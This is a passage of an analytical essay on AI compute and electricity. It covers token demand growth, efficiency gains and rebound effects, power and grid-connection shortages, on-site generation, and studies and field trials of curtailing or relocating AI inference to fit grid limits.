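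Two of the proxies are token counts. Google was processing about 1.2 billion tokens per second, and the newsletter Exponential View put the total for all providers at around 5 billion. Epoch estimated that both were growing around tenfold a year. These counts mix input with output and small models with large ones. A token from a tiny model that summarizes search results takes far less energy than one from a frontier model, so tokens can grow tenfold while computing grows much less. The supply figure, unlike this demand figure, holds the model fixed.

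Epoch's other proxies are reports of heavy use at individual companies. Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in one month, which Epoch converts to about 1 million output tokens per employee per day by assuming 25 input tokens for each output token. Apple reportedly lets some engineers spend up to $300 a day on tokens, enough to buy 5 million output tokens from Claude Opus 4.7 or 25 million from Kimi. If all of the roughly 14 million software engineers who use AI daily used it this heavily, Epoch estimates that they would need 200 million to 4 billion output tokens per second. The Blackwell chips sold by the end of 2025 could supply 500 million per second at the longest context length.

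Neither Apple's figure nor Meta's gives a growth rate. Apple's is a limit on spending, and Meta's covers one month and includes staff who aren't engineers. Most programmers don't have an employer with Meta's budget, but heavy users are already well past Apple's limit. ITPro's *OpenAI says some researchers are blowing through $7,000 in AI tokens* reports that researchers at OpenAI use around $600 of tokens a day.

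Google's more recent numbers point to slower growth. Google's *Alphabet investor presentation* (2026) gives 3.2 quadrillion tokens a month, up from 9.7 trillion two years earlier. But most of that 330-fold increase came in the first year. Google had already reached 980 trillion by July 2025, and growth since then has been roughly fourfold a year. Traffic from developers and companies that connect their own software to Google's models grew at a similar rate, from 7 billion tokens a minute to nearly 32 billion in the year to the third quarter of 2026, as Rijo (2026) reports in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*.

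Fourfold growth in traffic is close to the growth in supply, perhaps because supply is limiting traffic. A provider can't process more tokens than its chips can handle, so when chips are short, traffic measures supply. In *Q2 2026 earnings call*, Pichai (2026) said that Google was still "supply constrained". Demand at current prices could therefore be growing faster than fourfold, but we can't tell from traffic how much faster.

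The supply figures have also changed. Growth in computing capacity is now 2.6-fold, below Epoch's May figure, and growth in the capacity to run agents is 4.6-fold, above that figure.

With power growing 1.9-fold a year, tokens per kilowatt-hour would have to grow about 5.3-fold a year to keep up with tenfold growth in demand, or 2.1-fold for fourfold growth. Google's 4.5-fold cost reduction falls between the two. Whether efficiency can keep up with demand therefore depends mostly on how fast demand is growing, which nobody knows.

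### Whether cheaper tokens remove the limit

People who doubt that electricity will limit AI often argue that efficiency is improving fast enough to remove the limit. The usual answer is the rebound effect, in which people use more of something when it gets cheaper.

The size of the rebound depends on price elasticity, the percentage by which use rises when the price falls by one percent. If providers pass efficiency gains on to customers in full, electricity use falls only when the elasticity is below one. After a tenfold efficiency gain, for example, an elasticity of 0.7 would raise token use fivefold and halve electricity use, while an elasticity of 1.2 would raise token use 16-fold and electricity use by almost 60 percent.

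Mytton explains in *AI data center energy in 2026* that moving work from companies' own inefficient server rooms to large cloud facilities let digital services grow much faster than their electricity use. AI developers can't repeat this because they already use the efficient facilities. Google's recent numbers are more encouraging. If its traffic is growing fourfold a year and it is still cutting unit costs as fast as in 2025, its total cost of serving tokens is roughly flat.

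The evidence for a large rebound is that total use has grown sharply as tokens got cheaper. Allianz's *Thinking fast, building slow* cites a 280-fold fall in the cost of inference since 2022 and argues that efficiency alone cannot offset the resulting rebound. Ostrovsky finds that larger models and greater demand have outweighed the savings. However, the price cuts did not cause all of the growth in use. Models also became far more useful during those years, and Google added AI answers to its search engine, which increased use without users responding to lower prices.

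Kim, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Efficiency vs Demand in AI Electricity*, tried to separate the two causes by adding AI to a model of the US energy system. Raising the price elasticity from 0.2 to 1.2 changed electricity demand by no more than 5 percent. The income elasticity, which sets how much AI use grows as people get richer, mattered much more. Its highest value raised mid-century demand by about 150 percent. These elasticities are assumptions. The runs also held the energy per calculation fixed, so the price of AI probably moved too little to test the effect of a large cost cut.

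Their scenario for rapid efficiency gains, in which performance per joule doubles every 2.34 years, produced AI electricity demand so low that they considered it implausible. That rate is about 34 percent a year, slightly slower than the 40 percent Epoch reports for real hardware. Yet AI's actual electricity use is still rising steeply, so demand for AI must currently be growing much faster than the model assumes.

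The rebound effect matters less for the number of digital workers than for electricity bills. Under a power cap, a provider that doubles its tokens per kilowatt-hour can do twice as much work, however elastic demand is. If demand is elastic, customers use up the extra capacity, so the AI workforce grows but power stays scarce.

### Years until a billion digital workers

At 20 kWh per workday-equivalent, the estimate for the end of 2025 is 14 million digital workers, so reaching a billion requires a 71-fold increase. At 5 kWh, the estimate is 58 million, and the required increase is 17-fold. The number of years this takes is the logarithm of the increase divided by the logarithm of the yearly growth factor.

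| What grows | Growth per year | Years from 14 million | Years from 58 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power only | 1.9× | 6.7 | 4.4 |
| Chip efficiency only, in calculations | 1.4× | 12.7 | 8.5 |
| Chip efficiency only, in agent work | 2.4× | 4.9 | 3.3 |
| All efficiency gains, at Google's rate | 4.5× | 2.8 | 1.9 |
| Power and chip efficiency, in agent work | 4.6× | 2.8 | 1.9 |
| Power and all efficiency gains | 8.6× | 2.0 | 1.3 |
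| The same, if tokens per workday-equivalent double each year | 4.3× | 2.9 | 2.0 |

Adding power alone is not a realistic way to grow the AI workforce from 14 million, because AI would need about 2,100 GW, roughly 60 percent of the world's average electricity use. If tokens per workday-equivalent doubled each year, the AI workforce would shrink slightly even with this growth in power.

The efficiency-only rows, which assume AI power capacity stays at 30 GW, are optimistic. When power is growing 1.9-fold a year, nearly half the capacity is less than a year old, so new chips quickly raise average efficiency. If power stopped growing, owners would have to remove working chips to make room for better ones, and many would wait. Software gains would arrive sooner, but several have limits.

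All the rows also hold the quality of the work constant. A billion workers by the end of 2027 would be a billion agents roughly as capable as those of 2025, running on much smaller models. Companies that want the best model available give up most of the gain. Li and Bye's estimates for the chips shipped from 2025 through 2027 differ by a factor of 11 to 57 between agents running on a cheap model and agents running on a frontier one.

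In the fastest case starting from 14 million, AI power capacity would have to reach about 108 GW by the end of 2027, more than three times its level at the end of 2025.

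## How power shortages slow the installation of AI capacity

Reaching 108 GW of AI power capacity by the end of 2027 would mean adding about 78 GW in two years, all of which would need electricity as well as chips. Electricity can hinder this expansion by running out, arriving late or costing more. People call all three shortages, but they affect the number of digital workers very differently.

If no more electricity is available, AI faces a power cap, a limit on how much it can draw at once, and capacity stops growing when it reaches that limit. A delay in getting power shifts the same growth path later. A higher power cost doesn't delay installation, but the same budget buys less capacity. That effect is small. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Thoughts on the AI buildout* puts power generation at about 7 percent of a data center's cost, so doubling its price would raise the total by about 7 percent.

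The table below starts from the cautious estimate of 14 million digital workers at the end of 2025 and assumes that power capacity would otherwise double every year. Efficiency and the inference share stay constant. The last column also assumes that developers spend as much money as they would have anyway.

| End of year | No limit | Power cap of 100 GW | One-year delay | Power generation at double the cost |
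|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 14 million | 14 million | 14 million | 14 million |
| 2026 | 29 million | 29 million | 14 million | 27 million |
| 2027 | 58 million | 48 million | 29 million | 54 million |
| 2028 | 115 million | 48 million | 58 million | 108 million |

A cap on capacity reduces the number of AI workers by more each year, because once capacity reaches the cap, only efficiency gains can add workers. The delay always halves the number of workers, and the higher price always reduces it by about 7 percent.

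A company that needs grid power in 2027 faces something close to a cap on its AI capacity, but over ten years the same shortage looks like a delay. Rhodium Group's *The Impacts of Rising Electricity Demand from Data Centers on US Energy* (2026) models the US grid with different levels of data center demand, and higher demand adds very little grid capacity through 2030 but more in the following decade. S&P Global's *Navigating US data center energy demand* projects that the shortage will be worst through 2028 and 2029, when supply begins to catch up.

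### The cost of a delay

Suppose AI power capacity is C today and grows by a factor G every year, so that it reaches C × G^t after t years. If every new site opens d years late, capacity after t years is only what it would have been d years earlier, C × G^(t−d). Dividing the second expression by the first gives

share of capacity still running = G^(−d)

When AI capacity doubles every year, a one-year delay leaves half the capacity that would have been installed on schedule. A six-month delay leaves 71 percent, and a two-year delay leaves 25 percent. If inference keeps its share of the power, the number of digital workers falls in the same proportion.

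Delays reduce capacity so much at this pace because so much of the capacity is new. With yearly doubling, sites opened in the past twelve months make up half of all running capacity, and a one-year delay removes them. If capacity grew by 10 percent a year, the same delay would leave 91 percent of the on-time capacity. Once growth ends (G = 1), delayed capacity catches up to the on-time level, but a delay of d years still loses roughly d years of output at the final size.

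Usually only some projects are late. If planned capacity grows by a factor of G each year and a share s of new capacity always arrives d years late, the share of planned capacity that is running is 1 − s + s × G^(−d). Kathryn Burke of the insurance firm Marsh predicts that 50 to 60 percent of US data center projects will miss the one-to-two-year schedules that companies hope for (Osmonbekov 2026, *AI wants electricity now. The electric grid needs years to catch up*). If all of those projects were a year late and planned capacity doubled every year, 70 to 75 percent of planned capacity would be running.

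The formula includes only extra delay, because past growth rates already reflect the usual time it takes to build data centers. Capacity falls behind the trend only if the waits get longer. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that they lengthen by about a year for every tenfold increase in scale. A developer can buy chips in about half a year, but a very large power plant takes two to three years to build and a new chip factory takes four to five. If capacity doubles every year, a tenfold increase takes 3.3 years. An extra year of delay makes that 4.3 years, which cuts growth from 2-fold to 1.7-fold a year. Epoch's own extrapolation shows a larger slowdown because the delays accumulate in it, moving a trillion-dollar OpenAI cluster from around 2030 to around 2035.

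Longer waits for power slow the growth of a developer's total stock of chips before they slow its largest training runs. Epoch AI thinks the leading developers could keep increasing training computation fivefold a year for another year or two by using a larger share of their chips for training. That would leave a smaller share for inference, so the delay would first limit how many digital workers they could run.

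### The evidence that power is scarce

Arshad (2026), in *A ‘mismatch in timing’*, reports a calculation by the insurance broker Howden that the power going to US data centers has grown by an average of 19 percent a year since 2000, while grid capacity has grown by 2 percent. Because data centers started small, they took only about 5 percent of grid capacity in 2025, so 19 percent growth would use up about 1 percent of the grid's capacity a year, or half of what the grid adds. AI is growing much faster than that. If AI data centers use about 2 percent of US electricity, doubling them would take up roughly all of a year's grid growth. Howden estimates that data centers could keep their share of the grid at 5 percent through 2030 only by getting up to 58 percent of their power, about 110 GW, from outside the grid, which it considers unlikely.

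Data center growth is better compared with only the new capacity that a grid can rely on when demand peaks. Grid planners rate each power plant's contribution to this as its effective load carrying capability. Solar panels get a low rating because they all produce at the same hours, and each additional battery helps less once the short peaks are covered. *US Grid Constraints*, a SemiAnalysis report by Eliahou Ontiveros, Orejas and colleagues (2026), estimates that the US adds barely 15 GW of this firm capacity a year. It projects that US data centers will add 21 GW in 2026 and 84 GW in 2030, and that the grid's spare capacity will be gone by 2027. Factories and households need some of the new supply too. PJM, which runs the largest US grid, already fell about 6.5 GW short in its auction for 2027–28, securing reserves of 14.4 percent against a target of 20 percent.

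New power plants take time to bring online partly because of the process for connecting them to the grid. *Why American data centers can't plug in* (Works in Progress, 2026) describes how the grid operator simulates the network at peak demand with the new plant attached to find which lines or transformers would overload. The operator then quotes the developer a price for the upgrades, and the developer decides whether to go ahead. Operators take requests in the order they arrive, and when one developer drops out, they may have to redo the studies for those behind it. The median plant waited less than 20 months for a connection in 2005 and 55 months in 2023. For projects that started operating in 2025, Osmonbekov gives a median of five years from request to operation.

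Data centers wait in a separate queue for power. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues write that a utility may promise 500 megawatts for 2027, then move the date to 2029 because it can't get the transformers and breakers, often without paying a penalty. Gas turbines and the transformers that connect generators to the grid now take three to four years to arrive, up from about 18 months. Goldman Sachs also estimates that the US needs about 760,000 more power and grid workers by 2030 (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Goldman sees an AI bottleneck that can’t be vibe-coded away*). About 207,000 of these jobs are in transmission and distribution and require three to four years of training.

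Goldman projects that US data centers will be 45 GW short of power by 2028, in a paper that recommends power equipment and service companies to investors. The shortfall doesn't mean that 45 GW of chips will sit idle, because developers who foresee it will build elsewhere, generate their own power or order fewer chips.

In a few documented cases, equipment or buildings have had to wait for power. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in late 2025 that the company might have "a bunch of chips sitting in inventory that I can't plug in", as Redmond Magazine (2025) reported. He said he lacked "warm shells", meaning finished buildings with power, so slow construction was part of the problem. In Santa Clara, California, Digital Realty applied in 2019 to build a data center that was still an empty shell six years later, according to Fortune (2025). A nearby 48-megawatt project by Stack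 Infrastructure was also vacant. The city's utility doesn't expect to finish its $450 million upgrade until 2028. Digital Realty's building has no equipment installed, according to Government Technology, so no chips are sitting idle there.

Epoch's figures imply that 60 to 80 percent of the AI computing power sold by the end of 2025 was running. Since the total tripled that year, the delay formula gives an average lag of roughly two and a half to five and a half months between a chip's sale and its first use. Shipping and installation account for some of that lag, so power shortages can't have kept the average chip idle for long. However, the calculation misses chips that nobody ordered because there was nowhere to plug them in.

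### Ways around the shortage

In a December 2025 Epoch AI article, *Is almost everyone wrong about America's AI power problem?*, Anson Ho and three colleagues argued that power is less of a bottleneck than most people think. US electricity generation has been flat for decades, but so has demand. Ostrovsky expects supply to grow once demand rises, because chip buyers can afford the power.

If capacity doubles every year, a developer whose sites all open a year late has half the capacity it planned. Doubling its spending on generation raises its costs by about 7 percent. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues infer from Anthropic's margins that a gigawatt of AI capacity can bring in tens of billions of dollars of revenue a year. Developers should therefore be willing to pay a great deal to get power a few months sooner.

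Paying more for power equipment helps a single company more than it helps the industry as a whole. *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* (Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026) reports that buyers now put down deposits of 10 to 15 percent to hold a place in the queue for on-site power equipment. A richer buyer's deposit moves it ahead of a poorer buyer, but the number of turbines stays the same until manufacturers expand, which takes two to three years. Whether money shortens the delay for the whole industry depends on how quickly new suppliers appear. So far they have appeared faster than many expected. Bloom Energy, which makes fuel cells, and engine makers such as Wärtsilä have sold generating equipment to data centers when the big turbine manufacturers couldn't deliver in time.

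Most of this equipment goes into behind-the-meter power, which a data center generates on its own site, usually from natural gas. When xAI's Memphis data center opened in 2024, it could reportedly draw only 8 megawatts from the grid, so the company installed 422 megawatts of gas turbines. OpenAI and its partners plan a Stargate site in Shackelford County, Texas, that would run completely off-grid, with up to 1.4 gigawatts of gas generators, according to Latitude Media's *The great electron race*. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues expect on-site power to supply well over half of new US data centers from 2028. Companies mostly request on-site power for 2027 and 2028, while grid connections often slip toward 2030.

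Reliability used to be the main obstacle to running data centers without the grid. A grid connection with full backup can keep a site running 99.999 percent of the time, or all but about five minutes a year, and a stand-alone plant would need many spare generators to match that. AI companies have lowered their standards. Meta designs many of its own AI data centers for 99 percent, or up to 88 hours of outage a year, and leaves out the backup generators. Some Texas sites will combine grid power with on-site generation. For example, a 1,000-megawatt data center with its own generators could connect on condition that it never draws more than 100 megawatts from the grid. Agreeing to use less grid power when supply is short can also speed up a connection.

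On-site power also faces delays. The IEA counts 70 GW proposed but only 5.6 GW under construction, according to currentclimatedp's *The IEA Weighs in*. Gas plants also struggle to follow the large, rapid swings in AI data centers' power demand, so many sites will need batteries as well, according to the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*.

Permitting problems can also delay a campus that generates its own power. An Oracle campus that Stack Infrastructure is developing in New Mexico was meant to run entirely on its own gas plants, but state regulators found that one of them could emit more than twice the nitrogen oxides its application allowed for. In April 2026 Oracle switched to cleaner fuel cells, which still needed a new pipeline, and the state refused to let the pipeline cross public land. A federal review followed, and Knuhtsen and colleagues moved their forecast for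 the campus's first power from 2027 to 2029. With capacity doubling every year, a two-year delay across the industry would leave a quarter as much capacity running as there would be without the delay.

### Requests that nobody intends to build

The queues for grid connections make demand look larger than it is. Marsden Hanna, Google's head of energy policy, says some developers file several identical requests to see which is approved first (Daneman, 2026, *Data Center Demand Booming, but Supply Is Facing Constraints*). As of April 2026, the operator of Texas's main grid was assessing more than 410 GW of requests from large customers, nearly five times the state's record peak demand of about 85 GW. Knuhtsen and colleagues class 311 GW of these requests, all for data centers, as "phantom". Even the remaining 99 GW or so would more than double the state's peak demand if all of it were built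 and ran at full load. Severin Borenstein, an energy economist at Berkeley, said at the same conference as Hanna that everyone knows the projected demand is "not a real number". He also said there isn't enough capacity for the projects developers expect to bring online in the next three years.

Counting speculative projects also inflates the number of delays. In April 2026 news outlets reported that half of the US data center capacity due that year would be late or canceled, based on research by the firm Sightline Climate, which expected about 12 GW in 2026 and found only 5 GW under construction. Knuhtsen and colleagues at SemiAnalysis reply that the two largest cloud companies alone were building more than 5 GW for themselves. Over six months, their own forecast for the end of 2026 changed by about 1 percent for sites that the largest companies build for themselves and by less than 5 percent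 for sites they lease. SemiAnalysis sells these forecasts, so it has a reason to criticize rival numbers. But *AI Data Center Build Advances at Full Speed* (Arnold 2026) gives BloombergNEF's count of 15.9 GW under construction in the US in September 2025, which also suggests that Sightline's figure is too low, although some of those sites will open after 2026.

Burke's prediction that at least half of projects will be late is compatible with a stable forecast, because she compares projects with their developers' hopes, which SemiAnalysis had already discounted. Only delays that forecasters failed to anticipate reduce capacity below their forecasts. Local opposition could cause such delays. In June, Knuhtsen and colleagues played down local bans because they mostly covered places where nobody was building much. In November, Arshad reports, voters rejected data centers in 40 of 41 local ballot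 measures.

### Whether chips or power set the limit

The supplies of chips and power both limit how much AI capacity can be installed, and the two limits were close in 2026. If AI power capacity grows 1.9-fold from 30 GW, the new chips will need about 27 GW worldwide. Almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters were in the US in May 2025, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), so American sites would need about 20 GW of that. SemiAnalysis expects US data centers of all kinds to add 21 GW. A large gap between chip supply and power supply would be surprising, since the same companies plan for both.

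Opinions differ on whether power or chips will run short later. Dylan Patel, who runs SemiAnalysis, thinks the long-run limit is chip manufacturing, especially the lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes (summarized in Kandek 2026, *Dylan Patel from SemiAnalysis at Dwarkesh*). He also co-wrote the SemiAnalysis report that predicts a severe shortage of grid power. The two views are compatible if on-site generation can replace the grid and nothing can replace ASML's machines. Epoch's lead times also suggest that chips are the long-run limit, since a chip factory takes about two years longer to build than a large power plant.

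Litowitz, Polson and Sokolov get the opposite order, according to AI World's *From the chip to the grid* (2026). In their model, hardware limits American AI at 2024 levels of infrastructure, and power becomes the limit by 2028. They estimate output at 125 tokens per person per day, when the available energy would allow about 44,500. The gap is probably overstated, because Google alone was processing about 320 billion tokens a day in 2024, or more than 900 per American, though many of those went to users abroad. The 2028 date fits other evidence better, since S&P Global and SemiAnalysis also expect the grid to be tightest around then. The shortage of high-bandwidth memory may ease around the same time, which would leave power as the tighter limit.

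By then, a delay may reduce capacity by a smaller share. SemiAnalysis expects yearly additions in the US to quadruple between 2026 and 2030, growing about 41 percent a year. If total capacity eventually grew at that rate, a year's delay would leave it 29 percent lower instead of 50 percent.

### China and the Gulf

Unlike the US, China is short of advanced chips rather than power. It connected 429 GW of generating capacity to its grid in 2024, about ten times as much as the US, according to an analyst quoted in an opinion article in the Delaware Valley Journal. Wind and solar made up 83 percent of the increase, so much of it isn't firm. But the 54 GW of new coal and gas plants alone is more than three times the firm capacity that the US adds in a year. The US restricts the sale of advanced chips to China, and AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* puts China's share of the world's AI computing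 power at about 15 percent. China would therefore gain many digital workers from more chips but few from shorter waits for power.

Gulf states offer developers both energy and capital, according to the Carnegie Endowment. That makes the region an obvious place to build for American companies that can't get power at home, but little construction had followed by September 2025, when all of Europe, the Middle East and Africa had only 2.9 GW of data centers under construction, by BloombergNEF's count. The war in Iran has since made the region riskier. In April 2026 Epoch AI judged that a long crisis in the Strait of Hormuz probably wouldn't derail the growth of computing capacity. It could still slow data center construction and disrupt Gulf investment in AI, some of which funds projects in other countries.

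## Moving inference in time and place to avoid grid limits

An AI company that would otherwise wait years for a grid connection can sometimes get one sooner by agreeing to draw less power when supply is tight. This works because a grid that is short of power at its peak usually has plenty the rest of the time. Utilities can store only a little electricity, so they build enough plants and lines for the highest demand they expect, which may last a few hours a year. In 2024, 42 percent of the capacity on Texas's main grid was unused half the time, according to Works in Progress.

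A one-gigawatt data center that runs around the clock adds a gigawatt to the grid's peak demand, so serving it reliably requires new firm capacity. If it stops drawing power whenever the grid nears its peak, the peak doesn't rise, and existing plants can supply the site for the rest of the year by running more. Temporarily cutting grid use this way is called curtailment. The chips can keep running during curtailment if the site switches to its own batteries or generators.

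### How much new load the US grid could take

Norris, Profeta and colleagues at Duke University (2025) estimated in *Rethinking Load Growth* how much flexible load could connect without new power plants. They used hourly demand from 2016 to 2024 for 22 grid areas that serve 95 percent of US peak load, and treated each area's highest demand in summer and in winter as the limit for that season. They added a constant new load to every hour and counted any demand above the limit as energy the new load would have to give up. They raised the new load until the lost energy, averaged over the nine years, reached a chosen share of what the load could use in a year.

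| Energy given up | New load | Hours per year with some curtailment | Average length of a cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | 76 GW | 85 | 1.7 hours |
| 0.5% | 98 GW | 177 | 2.1 hours |
| 1% | 126 GW | 366 | 2.5 hours |
| 5% | 215 GW | 1,848 | 4.5 hours |

Most of these cuts are partial. Giving up 0.5 percent of the energy is equivalent to shutting the new load down completely for 44 hours a year, but the cuts are spread over 177 hours and average about a quarter of the load's power. In 88 percent of those hours, the load keeps at least half its power.

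Even the smallest figure is more than twice the world's AI power capacity at the end of 2025. But Norris and colleagues left out transmission, so a data center could stay under the regional peak and still overload a local line. Their figures are also nine-year averages, so some years would be worse. They may have underestimated the headroom, since grids keep reserves above their past peaks, but those reserves are for breakdowns and heat waves, and PJM is already short of its reserve target.

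Johnson, Blanford and Bistline (2026) tested the idea in *Siting and Curtailment Depth Limit the Grid Headroom*, using a model of hourly power generation in 16 US regions. Two of the researchers work at the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a nonprofit that does research for the electricity industry. The model held power plants and batteries at 2024 levels and put new load wherever it would need the least curtailment. It could add 10 GW with no curtailment and 50 GW with less than 0.1 percent of the energy lost, which is close to the Duke result.

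One objection is that the annual percentage doesn't show how deep the cuts are. At 50 GW, 14 of the 16 regions needed a cut of more than 90 percent in at least one hour. A data center that can slow its chips by a quarter would still have to switch off or run entirely on its own equipment in that hour. On-site generators would be expensive for the few hours they ran, and buying them could mean waiting in the same equipment queues that flexibility was supposed to avoid.

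This is a serious problem mainly for sites that must never go down. At 50 GW, the average region needed some curtailment in only 16 hours a year. A site that shut down completely during those hours would lose 0.2 percent of its computing for the year.

Location is a bigger problem. EPRI expects 49 GW of new data center load between 2024 and 2030, about 13 GW in the South Atlantic region, which includes Virginia. The model would put less than 4 GW there. If developers build at the sites they have announced and no new power plants open, South Atlantic data centers would face more than 550 hours of curtailment a year and lose about 2 percent of their energy.

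Johnson and colleagues call their results upper bounds because they also left out local transmission, extreme weather and growth in other demand. However, they assumed that no region had spare reserves in 2024, so a region that did would have more headroom than they estimate.

In a more detailed study, Camus (2025), a grid-software company, worked with Princeton University and the modeling firm encoord to test six sites in one PJM utility's territory. Canary Media reports that a 500-megawatt data center with a flexible connection could open three to five years sooner if it also supplied its own power at peak times. Latitude Media's *A Google-backed blueprint for FERC’s data center fast lane* explains that each site could mix guaranteed service with service that the grid may interrupt. Making a fifth of the service interruptible would cut the cost of supplying each new gigawatt from $764 million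 to $686 million, according to Utility Dive. Opening sooner is worth more to a developer than this saving of about 10%.

### Field trials

Trials show that AI clusters can follow a grid operator's instructions, though the clusters tested have been very small. *Turning AI Data Centers into Grid-Interactive Assets* (2025) describes a trial in Phoenix in which 256 Nvidia GPUs cut their power by 25 percent for three hours, taking 15 minutes to ramp down and 15 to ramp up.

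*Power-Flexible AI Data Centers* (Williams, Colangelo and colleagues, 2026) reports a harder test in London on 96 newer GPUs drawing 130 kW. Over five days, the grid company National Grid and EPRI sent 22 sets of instructions, some without warning. The cluster cut its power by about 30 percent within 40 seconds in one emergency test and by 40 percent within about a minute in others. It also held cuts of 10 to 40 percent for two to ten hours. There were more than 200 power targets, and the cluster met them all.

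In the London trial, high-priority jobs kept nearly their full speed because the software slowed or delayed training, fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) and batch inference (requests that nobody is waiting for). The trial therefore shows little about a service that mostly handles requests from customers waiting for a response. A one-gigawatt site is also nearly 8,000 times as large as the trial, and many of the people who ran the trial work for Emerald AI, which sells the control software.

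In a separate test of interactive inference, Williams and colleagues used two clusters of 80 GPUs each, in Virginia and Chicago. During a winter peak, they limited the power of the Virginia GPUs for three hours and took some of them out of service. A load balancer sent about 10 percent of the traffic to Chicago. Users of the Virginia cluster would have waited about 30 milliseconds longer for the first token. The test was small, raising Chicago's power by only 3.1 kW, and the requests came from a benchmarking tool rather than real customers.

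### Rules that reward flexibility

Regulation has moved more slowly than the engineering. A 2025 Texas law requires large new customers to install equipment that lets the grid disconnect them remotely, and to cut their electricity use in emergencies. The state began putting the law into effect in 2026, according to *Shift or curtail?* (Khanal, Roh and colleagues, 2026). The law doesn't pay customers for this flexibility.

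In June 2026, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates interstate transmission, ordered the six regional grid operators it oversees to justify or reform their rules for large customers and to develop services for flexible ones. Commissioner David LaCerte said FERC will dictate the solutions if the operators fail, according to Howland (2026), *6 takeaways from FERC's data center interconnection decision*.

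In October FERC rejected most of PJM's plan to curtail large customers that lacked matching new generation, finding that it intruded on the states' authority and appeared discriminatory (Howland 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*). In November PJM proposed to review requests from power plants and large customers together within a year, while other operators' filings covered flexibility and customers that bring their own capacity, so developers still can't count on the same terms in every region (Howland 2026, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*).

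Google, Nvidia, Emerald AI and others launched the AI Energy Management Alliance in September 2026 to lobby for faster grid connections for sites that make verifiable commitments to flexibility. The alliance claims that the existing US grid could take about 100 GW of flexible load, which Johnson and colleagues consider about twice what is practical. In their model, 100 GW would lead to some curtailment in 146 hours a year on average, and nearly every region would have at least one hour with a cut of more than 90 percent.

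### Delaying or slowing inference

The easiest way to cut power without losing customers is to postpone batch jobs, such as summarizing an archive overnight. Some providers already charge less for work that can wait. But the delayed work needs idle chips later. Suppose a site is normally 90 percent busy and loses a quarter of its computing capacity for three hours. Once full capacity returns, it can catch up in four and a half hours by using the spare 10 percent. A site that is always fully busy can't catch up, so it does less work that year.

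Operators can also slow the chips by limiting their power. In the Virginia trial, Williams and colleagues capped each 700-watt GPU at 375 watts. Since GPUs use only 40 to 60 percent of a site's power, a cap like that lowers the site's draw by roughly a fifth to a quarter. Slowing the chips should reduce output only slightly while they generate answers, because they are mostly waiting for memory, but it delays the processing of long inputs. The Virginia trial doesn't show how much output is lost to the cap, because the operators also removed GPUs. Khanal and colleagues cite measurements that put the flexibility of typical AI workloads at 18 to 55 percent of average power.

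Switching to smaller models could save much more power. Li and Bye estimate that it lets each chip run at least 11 times as many agents, so a provider could keep answering every customer through a deep cut in power use if worse answers were acceptable for a few hours. That may be fine for routine customer complaints, but it is riskier for an agent halfway through a programming job. A customer who has paid for a particular model may also not accept a substitute. Williams and colleagues didn't test this option in London or Virginia.

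### Sending requests elsewhere

A provider with sites in several regions can move inference between them without reducing its quality. Long and Lee (2025), in *Bridging the Gap*, point out that a signal takes about 170 milliseconds to travel from New York to Tokyo, while ChatGPT can take 20 seconds to write a long answer. Even an agent that needs 100 such signals would lose only 17 seconds on a job that may last tens of minutes. Voice assistants and other services that must reply almost instantly can tolerate much less delay.

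Ongoing conversations are harder to move to another region than new ones, because the servers handling a conversation keep its history cached in memory. Coding agents take more than 95 percent of their input from the cache, so if one moved without it, the new site would have to process at least 20 times as much input as usual at the next step, before it had its own cache. With 15 minutes' warning, a provider could avoid much of this extra processing by sending new conversations elsewhere and letting short ones finish where they are.

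The other site also needs a copy of the model. A 100-gigabit-per-second link can carry Kimi K2.6's 500 gigabytes of weights in 40 seconds. The main expense is keeping them loaded, because they take up chip memory that could serve other customers. Text needs little network capacity, though video needs far more. At roughly four bytes per token, the 5 billion tokens per second that providers were processing worldwide in early 2026 come to about 160 gigabits per second, which two such links could carry.

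Legal limits on moving inference apply mainly at national borders. European Union law generally lets companies send personal data outside the EU only if the data will be adequately protected there, and hospitals, banks and governments often set stricter terms in their contracts. Shifting requests from Virginia to Illinois raises fewer legal problems.

Regional grids are rarely all short of power at once. In a paper summarized by the University of Chicago, the graduate student Chris Dunlap used four years of electricity prices to study 200 hours of stress on the Northern Illinois grid. In 198 of those hours, at least one other US grid region was operating normally. The other two were during a cold snap in January 2024. Dunlap estimates that data centers used mostly for inference could commit to cutting about 40 percent of their demand on request, counting on-site power.

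A region with normal electricity prices may still have no idle chips to handle requests from a region where the grid is strained. If AI chips are scarce, its chips are already busy, and accepting the requests means displacing lower-priority work. A provider that keeps spare chips for busy hours can use those, but fewer may be free on summer afternoons, when air conditioning strains the grid and offices send many of their requests.

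The benefit to the grid also varies by country. Khanal and colleagues modeled data centers whose load was 30 percent fixed, 50 percent movable in time or place, and 20 percent interruptible. In PJM, this flexibility lowered the cost of running and expanding the power system by about 6 percent in 2028, mostly because work could move between zones. In South Korea it saved only about 0.3 percent, mainly by moving work to midday, when solar power is abundant.

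### Training runs are harder to move

Training a large model requires thousands of linked chips that constantly exchange results, so the whole run stops if some of them do. EPRI's *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), written with Epoch AI, puts the largest training runs at 100 to 150 megawatts and projects more than 4 gigawatts by 2030. Developers have kept training synchronized between data centers 15 to 50 miles apart, but sites this near each other often depend on the same grid.

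A single 135 kW rack can serve Kimi K2.6, so inference can go wherever there is a modest amount of spare power. A 4 GW training run, by contrast, needs the equivalent of four large nuclear reactors in one area or very good connections between areas.

Training is easier to postpone than inference because a developer can save its progress and resume hours later without making customers wait. A large cut in power still idles very expensive chips, though, and the delay may matter to a developer racing to finish a model. Power limits are therefore likely to affect where training happens more than where inference does.

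### Small sites, other countries and users' own devices

Spreading inference over many small sites uses grid connections too small for a training campus. A 10-megawatt site can power about 70 racks and avoids many of the delays of building a new high-voltage line. But small sites tend to be less efficient. By Epoch's overhead factors, the same computing takes about 17 percent more electricity at a typical operator's site than at one of the largest cloud companies' sites. Each site also needs its own spare chips for busy hours unless it can send requests to other sites.

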